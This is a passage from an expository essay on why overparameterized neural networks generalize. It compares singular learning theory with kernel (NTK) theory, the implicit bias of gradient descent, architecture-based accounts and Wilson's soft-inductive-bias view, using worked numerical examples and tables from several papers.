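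When parameters outnumber examples, even an ordinary posterior can come close to interpolating. With a standard normal prior on each coefficient in the benign example, the posterior mean misses each noisy label by only about a hundredth of the noise and predicts about as well as the minimum-norm solution. A single draw from this posterior has a squared error of about 99 on new examples, because the data leave most of the million weak coefficients undetermined. If SGD returned such a draw, its overfitting would not be benign in this model.

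When Murfet and Skalse discussed whether infinite data is the right limit, Murfet pointed Skalse to a different Bayesian treatment by his colleague Liam Hodgkinson. *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (2023) takes the temperature to zero instead of taking the sample size to infinity, so the posterior concentrates on the parameters that fit the data exactly. The paper replaces the overparameterized model with an underparameterized one that has the same marginal likelihood, then applies classical approximations to the replacement.

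The limit is easy to work out for linear regression. With data matrix X, a normal prior of variance τ² on each coefficient and minimum-norm solution ŵ, minus the log of the marginal likelihood becomes

‖ŵ‖²/(2τ²) + ½ log det(XXᵀ) + (n/2) log(2πτ²).

For the earlier model with 100 examples and τ² = 4/p, this averages about 325 nats with 110 features, 221 with 200 and 223 with 1,000. The minimum-norm errors, 11.5, 3.0 and 3.7, put the models in the same order. Ranking them by λ, which is 55, 100 and 500, would put the 110-feature model first, although it has the largest error. This approach describes interpolators through the prior, the size of the solution and the spectrum of the data. It does not extend Watanabe's expansion, and λ does not appear in it.

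### Occam's razor for interpolators

Many explanations of benign overfitting appeal to simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same three steps in most of them:

1. The learning algorithm has an implicit preference among the models that fit the data, such as the preference of gradient descent for a small norm.
2. This preference is a preference for simple models.
3. Simple models generalize better.

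They know of no theorem behind the third step and argue that the word "simplicity" stands in for one. Whether one model is simpler than another also depends on the language used to describe it, and a parameterization is one such language. They discuss ways to fill the gap, such as assuming the world is simple, or that the way people collect and organize data produces simple patterns. They think the first assumption is too strong to be credible in general, and endorse none of the options.

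Bartlett and colleagues' theorem illustrates such an assumption in a linear model. The minimum-norm solution predicts well in the example because the true function depends on the ten strong features. If it depended on the weak ones instead, the same rule would still fit every training label but would recover only about 1 per cent of the signal.

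## Singular learning theory beside kernel, implicit-bias and architecture explanations

Every learner, like the minimum-norm rule, needs some match with its data. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, give a version of the "no free lunch" theorem. For any method of learning a yes-or-no label from n examples, there is a true function on which its expected error is at least

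½ − n/(2 × the number of possible inputs).

Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 possible combinations, so any method that learns from 64 examples will have an error of at least ¼ on some function, the same as memorizing half the table and guessing the rest. Murfet's question (ii), why neural networks in particular suit real data, therefore can't be answered without a claim about the data. Other researchers have tried to explain a network's preferences by the kernel of a very wide network, by gradient descent, or by how the units connect, and none of these explanations depends on singularities.

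### Kernel regression

In a very wide network each weight hardly has to move during training, because the output sums over so many units that tiny changes add up to a good fit. If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output is almost linear in the change:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

Training then amounts to linear regression on the features ∇f(w₀, x). The predictions depend on these features only through the dot products between the features of pairs of inputs, which make up the neural tangent kernel (NTK). *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide, fully trained network is equivalent to regression with this kernel.

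Unlike singular learning theory, kernel theory has a formula for the error at realistic sample sizes. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived it with a method from statistical physics. They split the target into the kernel's eigenfunctions, a set of uncorrelated functions of the input. Each has an eigenvalue η_i, which measures how strongly the kernel favours it. If t_i is the target's variance along eigenfunction i and σ² is the noise variance, the average squared error is

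E = [ Σ t_i · (κ/(κ + nη_i))² + σ²γ ] / (1 − γ).

Here κ solves κ = (ridge penalty) + Σ κη_i/(κ + nη_i), and γ = Σ nη_i²/(κ + nη_i)². The fraction κ/(κ + nη_i) is the share of eigenfunction i that the learner has not learned after n examples.

For example, let η_i = 1/i², with no noise, no ridge penalty and 100 examples. The fraction reaches one half at about the 64th eigenfunction. If the target is the 10th eigenfunction, the error is about 0.1 per cent of the target's variance. If the target is the 640th, the error is about 196 per cent, because the learner misses nearly all of the target and also fits it with other eigenfunctions, as it would fit noise.

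Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for telling 0 from 1 as for telling 8 from 9, but the 0-versus-1 target had more of its variance on the top eigenfunctions, and its error fell faster. The formula matched both error curves.

Computing the eigenfunctions used to require building the kernel matrix for the dataset. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with an approximation, proved for normally distributed data in two limiting cases. The eigenfunctions are roughly polynomials in the principal components of the inputs, and each eigenvalue is a product of the components' variances times a constant that depends on the polynomial's degree. With variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.01 and equal constants, the product of the first two components has an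 eigenvalue of 0.5 and the third component alone has 0.01, so the kernel learns the product first. The predicted learning curves matched experiments on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. Feature-learning networks also learned these polynomials in the predicted order on CIFAR-5m.

When all p eigenvalues are equal, the formula reduces to the double-descent formulas for linear regression in the large-size limit, including the peak. When n is far larger than p, the error tends to σ²p/n. With unit noise this equals Watanabe's 2λ/n, so the two theories agree where both apply.

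The kernel theory fails where the kernel itself changes during training. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, and compared it with its own kernels. They fitted the test error to a power of n:

| Learner | Exponent | Error left after ten times more data |
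|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 49% |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 61% |
| Kernel of the finite network at its starting weights | 0.185 | 65% |

Vyas and colleagues found that widening a network trained on a fixed set of 4,000 images first lowered its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. They also extracted kernels from trained networks and used each one to fit the same 500 examples. Kernels from networks trained on more data did better. Part of what a network learns from data is therefore a better kernel, and a theory that fixes the kernel in advance does not account for this.

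### Implicit bias of gradient descent

Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training data exactly, and the path of gradient descent determines which one it reaches. In linear regression with weights starting at zero, gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution. In a linear classifier with logistic loss, the weights keep growing and the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the gradient, so the weights turn towards the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. When the model is a product of matrices, small starting weights favour low-rank solutions.

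The preference can depend on the starting point even when the model and the data stay the same. Let the output be β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, with β_i = u_i² − v_i², and train u and v by gradient descent with very small steps. The only training example is x = (1, 0.5) with label 1. If every u and v starts at s, then throughout training

β_i = 2s² · sinh(x_i·τ)

for some number τ that is the same for both coefficients, and training stops when β₁ + 0.5β₂ = 1. Starting from s = 1 gives β = (0.80, 0.39), close to the minimum-norm solution (0.8, 0.4). Starting from s = 0.01 gives (0.995, 0.010), which is nearly sparse.

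If the true coefficients are (1, 0) and the inputs are independent with unit variance, the small initialization gives an error of 0.0001 and the large one gives 0.19. If the coefficients are (0.8, 0.4), the small initialization gives an error of 0.19. The learning coefficient λ is 1 for both true functions, so it does not distinguish between them. The Bayesian posterior slightly favours the sparse function, (1, 0), through the multiplicity.

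Gerbelot and colleagues analyse networks of this kind and find that the loss function and depth also change the preference. They give the standard reason why a small norm helps. With normalized inputs, logistic loss, n training examples and a weight vector of length at most B, the excess loss is at most a constant times B/√n, however many weights there are. For B = 10 and n = 50,000, B/√n is about 0.045.

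Such proofs mostly cover linear models, linear networks and infinitely wide networks. For ordinary deep networks, nobody has a formula for what gradient descent minimizes among the solutions that fit the training data. The experiments that compared SGD with guessing suggest that SGD is biased toward some of these solutions, at least on very small datasets.

### Architecture

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, trained three kinds of network on the same 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, with a small learning rate and no weight decay. The convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image. One version then flattens the result into a long list, while the other averages each filter's output over all positions. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

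| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 networks | Infinite-width kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56.7 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| Convolutional, averaged over positions | 80.3 | 84.1 | 77.0 |

Architecture changes the accuracy of a single network by more than 30 points. The kernels differ by 19 points. Kernel regression is linear in its features and has no singular points, so much of the benefit of convolution does not depend on singularities. In the table, the kernel also beats a single fully connected network by 10 points, which complicates the case against kernels. Averaging 64 networks closes that gap, and this improvement resembles the advantage of the Bayes error over the Gibbs error.

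A sufficiently wide fully connected network can compute anything that a convolutional one can, so the difference in how well they generalize must come from how training sets the weights. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) prove that if the starting weights come from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, rotating all the training and test inputs doesn't change the predictions of a fully connected network trained by SGD. The network therefore does equally well on photographs and on photographs that the same random rotation of pixel space has made unrecognizable.

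Their warm-up example shows why this takes more training data. Each input has d entries, with +1 or −1 in one random position and zeros elsewhere, and the label is the sign of the nonzero entry. A learner that ignores rotations can use only the lengths of the inputs and the dot products between them. If a test input's nonzero entry is in a position that did not occur in training, its dot product with every training input is zero whatever its sign, so the learner can only guess. With d/2 examples, at least half of the positions are new and the error is at least 25 per cent. A learner that adds up all the entries needs only one example.

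In the paper's main result, the label says whether the first or second half of the input's d entries has the larger sum of squares. A small convolutional network needs a fixed number of examples to learn this task, regardless of d. Any learner that is unaffected by rotations of the input needs on the order of d² examples, and d² is about 9.4 million for small colour images with 3,072 entries. The optimizer Adam is affected by rotations but not by reordering the entries, and the paper proves a gap of order d for it on another task.

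Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, separated two properties of convolution, locality (each unit sees only one patch) and weight sharing (all patches use the same filter). Their inputs have k patches of d numbers each. A fixed pattern, with a plus or minus sign, appears in one random patch, noise fills the rest, and the label is the sign. A 32×32 colour image in 4×4 patches would have k = 64 and d = 48. With a noise variance of 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their results give:

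| Network | Formula | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least k²d | 196,608 |
| Local, separate filters | between kd and k(k + d) | 3,072 to 7,168 |
| Convolutional | at most k + d | 112 |

The fully connected network needs k times as many samples to locate the patches, and k times as many again to learn the pattern separately in each one. Local connections remove the first factor of k, and shared filters remove the second.

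These gaps depend on tasks that fit convolution exactly. Architecture also cannot be the whole explanation, because the convolutional networks in the random-label experiments fitted labels that carried no information. Networks can also learn the preference when their architecture does not enforce it. Andrew Gordon Wilson points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that trained vision transformers can respond to shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks do.

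### Wilson's case for older theory

Wilson (2025) argues that overparameterization, benign overfitting and double descent are neither peculiar to neural networks nor mysterious. He attributes all three to "soft inductive biases", where a model can express almost anything but is biased toward some solutions. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly.

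The theory he relies on is decades old. Give each possible solution h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h at once,

test error ≤ training error + √( [log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)] / (2n) ).

If one sets P(h) by the length of the compressed file that stores h, a large network that compresses well has a guaranteed bound on its error. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters. By the formula above, a network with no training errors on 50,000 images would reach that figure if it compressed to about 4,000 bits. That is about 2,750 nats, which equals λ ln n for a λ of 254, with no constant term.

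The preference can come from any source. If P(h) is the probability that a random network computes h, the formula gives the parameter-volume account, a connection that *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes. Under Wilson's view, singular learning theory is therefore one way to calculate a preference, and question (i) had an answer before anyone applied the theory to deep learning. This is right for an upper bound on the error, but Watanabe's theorem adds the exact rate for a Bayesian learner with a large sample.

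The formula can certify a trained network once someone has measured its compressed size, but it does not predict that training will produce a compressible one. Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks compress better. He also argues that the biases of stochastic optimizers are not necessary for good generalization, and cites two experiments. In one, gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as SGD on large residual networks. This is evidence against the importance of minibatch noise, but full-batch gradient descent has its own biases. The other is the guess-and-check result that Peleg and Hein traced to poor starting weights for SGD.

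In Wilson's view, representation learning is mainly what distinguishes neural networks. A polynomial or a kernel method combines fixed basis functions, whereas a network also learns the basis functions from the data. Singular learning theory and kernel theory differ most on this point, and Watanabe has directly compared models with fixed and learned basis functions.

### Watanabe's comparison of trained and fixed input weights

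In a paper from July 2026, Watanabe studies a network with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs,

f(x) = Σ a_h tanh(b_h · x),

with a standard normal prior on every weight. In one version he draws the input weights b at random, freezes them and lets the learner infer only the output weights a. This is regression with a fixed kernel. In the other version the learner infers both. The true function is zero, so every hidden unit is redundant, and the noise has unit variance.

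With b frozen, the H functions tanh(b_h · x) are linearly independent, and only a = 0 gives the zero function. The model is regular, λ is half the number of output weights, and the Bayes error is

HN/(2n).

With b trained, a unit contributes nothing if either a_h or b_h is zero. As in the loss a²b², the two sets of solutions cross, so the model is singular. (The paper's abstract has the two cases the wrong way round.) Watanabe bounds the error by

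α(M) · H^(M/(M+1)) · N^(1/(M+1)) / n, with α(M) = (M/2) · (2/(M − 1)!)^(1/(M+1)).

The bound comes from the construction used above for a single input, in which the learner shrinks all the input weights together. As H grows, the bound grows more slowly than the frozen network's error. The difference is large for one input, where the bound grows as √H, and slight for many inputs, because the number of terms of each order rises quickly with the number of inputs, M.

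For M = N = 1 and H = 10,000, freezing the input weights raises λ from 50 to 5,000. For M = N = 100 and the same H, Watanabe gives 500,000/n for the frozen network and at most about 13,737/n for the trained one. The second figure is too low because the closed formula assumes that H is far larger than the number of products the inputs can form, and 100 inputs already form 171,700 cubic products. Minimizing his underlying bound directly at these sizes gives 170,000/n, as does Kurumadani's bound. Training the input weights still lowers the bound, but by a factor of 3 instead of 36.

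Watanabe also proves an inequality that holds for every sample size, true distribution and model. Let Z(b) be the probability of the data under the model with frozen weights b. The frozen version's free energy, averaged over random draws of b, is the average of −log Z(b), while the trained version's free energy is −log of the average of Z(b). Because the logarithm is concave, the trained version's free energy is never larger than the frozen version's average. The learner that infers b therefore has a total error over the first n examples no higher than the frozen version's, on average over draws of b.

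This is a strong result against freezing random features, and it does not involve singularities. The same proof would work if b were the slope of an ordinary regression line. The result compares the trained network with a typical random kernel, so a kernel chosen well for the task could still do better.

The two formulas in 1/n describe a narrower situation. They require n to be much larger than H, whereas kernel theory usually takes the width to be much larger than n. Watanabe's derivation for frozen weights also shows how slowly the limit can arrive. The error is roughly

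(N/2) · Σ ν_h/(nν_h + 1),

where the ν_h are the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products between features. A direction counts fully only when n is well above 1/ν_h. With one input the tanh features are so alike that nearly all the eigenvalues are minute, and the frozen network would reach 5,000/n only at astronomically large n. The hundredfold advantage in that case is therefore not a prediction about real datasets.

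If the true function is zero, there is also nothing useful to learn. Watanabe divides the error into parts that come from approximating the target, estimating the needed units, and having redundant units. His theorem concerns only the redundant units. For the approximation error, he relies on Andrew Barron's 1993 result that learned basis functions approximate suitably smooth targets much better than fixed ones. He finds the error from estimating the needed units hard to compare.

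### Learning coefficients for different architectures

Singular learning theory can compare architectures by computing λ for the same true function under each. This is easy for a regression version of the task in Li and colleagues, where the inputs are normally distributed and the target is the sum of squares of the first d/2 input entries minus the sum of squares of the rest.

A fully connected network with at least d squaring units can express every quadratic function of the inputs, which has d(d + 1)/2 free coefficients. The target uses all d dimensions, so λ is half that number, or 2,360,064 for d = 3,072. A convolutional network with a single filter weight w, shared by all positions, and one output weight for each half has output

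a₁w² · (sum of squares of the first half) + a₂w² · (sum of squares of the second half).

Matching the target constrains two numbers, so λ = 1. The ratio between the two values of λ is of order d², like the gap that Li and colleagues proved for SGD. Their argument also covers a Bayesian learner if its prior on the first-layer weights is the same in every direction, because rotating the inputs and those weights together changes neither the prior nor the outputs.

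For deeper networks, *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) bounds λ for convolutional ReLU networks larger than the network that generated the data. With skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the bound is half the number of parameters in the generating network, no matter how many extra filters and layers the learner has.

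Without skip connections, surplus filters still add nothing to the bound, but surplus layers do. In a fully connected network, a later layer can undo whatever a surplus layer does. A convolution mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and later convolutions generally cannot undo the mixing. In the proof, each surplus layer therefore has to copy its input precisely, which adds half the number of its weights and biases to the bound. If the generating network has 64 filters in its last convolutional layer, that comes to 18,464 per surplus layer, or 0.37 nats of error at 50,000 examples.

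Nagayasu and Watanabe checked the bounds by sampling the posterior of very small networks on 4×4 images, with a generating network of two convolutional layers. Each error is an average over ten runs, with its standard error:

| Convolutional layers | Skip connections | n × test error | Bound on λ | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 16.0 ± 1.9 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | no | 10.0 ± 0.9 | 32 | 99 |
| 4 | no | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 51 | 173 |
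| 3 | yes | 11.4 ± 2.3 | 13 | 99 |
| 4 | yes | 15.6 ± 1.2 | 13 | 173 |

All five errors are below d/2, and depth raises the error much less with skip connections than without. But three of the five exceed the theoretical upper bound, one by three standard errors, and without skip connections three layers had a lower error than two. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute this to the sampler, which may not have run long enough. The experiment supports the direction the theory predicts but not the exact values.

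This explains a design that was already successful. Residual networks made skip connections standard, and they were invented to solve an optimization problem, the failure of training loss to fall properly in very deep networks. The Bayesian bound does not address that problem because it assumes that the learner has the whole posterior. To predict a better design, someone would have to compute λ for several untried architectures on a plausible true function, choose the architecture with the lowest value, and then find that it generalizes best. The convolutional calculation shows that such a comparison is possible in principle. For real images, however, the true function is unknown, and ranking trained networks by the measured λ̂ has already given misleading results for networks of different widths.

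### How far the accounts can be combined

In his interview with Filan, Murfet said that kernel methods describe a network well at the start of training, and he called their use in choosing learning rates probably the main success of deep learning theory. He regarded their relevance away from the starting weights as a hypothesis. He expected kernel theory and singular learning theory to connect eventually, since true mathematical statements cannot contradict each other.

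Singular learning theory and kernel explanations may connect through the scale of the initial weights, which can determine whether a network behaves like a kernel or learns features. Murfet speculated that this scale would enter the free energy through the prior, in the constant term. That term does not affect the large-sample limit, but in a small network his group studied, it was large enough to matter at the sample sizes used in the experiments.

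Another is a Bayesian theory in which the width and the sample size grow together. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved this case for deep linear networks, taking the limit in which the posterior contains only weights that fit the data exactly. With one hidden layer, a network wider than n and a prior of variance 1, the effect of learning is to multiply the kernel by a factor u that solves

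1 − u = (n/width) · (1 − r/u),

where r measures how hard the labels are to fit with the original kernel. If n is tiny compared with the width, u is 1 and the kernel stays fixed. If n is half the width, u is 1.69 for hard labels with r = 4 and 0.68 for easy ones with r = ¼. The data therefore change the kernel at finite width, which the fixed-kernel limit rules out. A rough extension to ReLU networks of modest depth agreed well with simulations.

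The clearest disagreement is between singular learning theory and implicit bias, because the posterior does not depend on the path of training. The table compares the accounts:

| Account | Takes as given | Predicts at finite n | Covers | Compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Bayesian learning, a true distribution, fixed d and growing n | λ/n once n is large enough, with no general formula before that | Cheap surplus parameters, changes of solution as n grows | Architecture and soft preferences; kernel theory when n far exceeds the number of features; implicit bias only if SGD resembles posterior sampling |
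| Kernel theory | Weights that stay near their start, the kernel's spectrum, the target | The whole learning curve, including constants | Double descent, benign overfitting, the order of learning; no feature learning | Implicit bias, since regression without a penalty gives the minimum-norm solution; architecture, which sets the kernel |
| Implicit bias | Optimizer, loss and starting weights | Exact solutions in linear models, norm-based bounds elsewhere | Interpolators that predict well, effects of the starting weights | Kernel theory, architecture and soft preferences |
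| Architecture | Locality and symmetry in the data | Sample-size gaps up to constants | The advantage of convolution on images | All the others |
| Soft preferences (Wilson) | A prior fixed before seeing the data | An upper bound from training error and compressed size | Overparameterization, the difference between true and random labels | All the others, since each can supply the preference |
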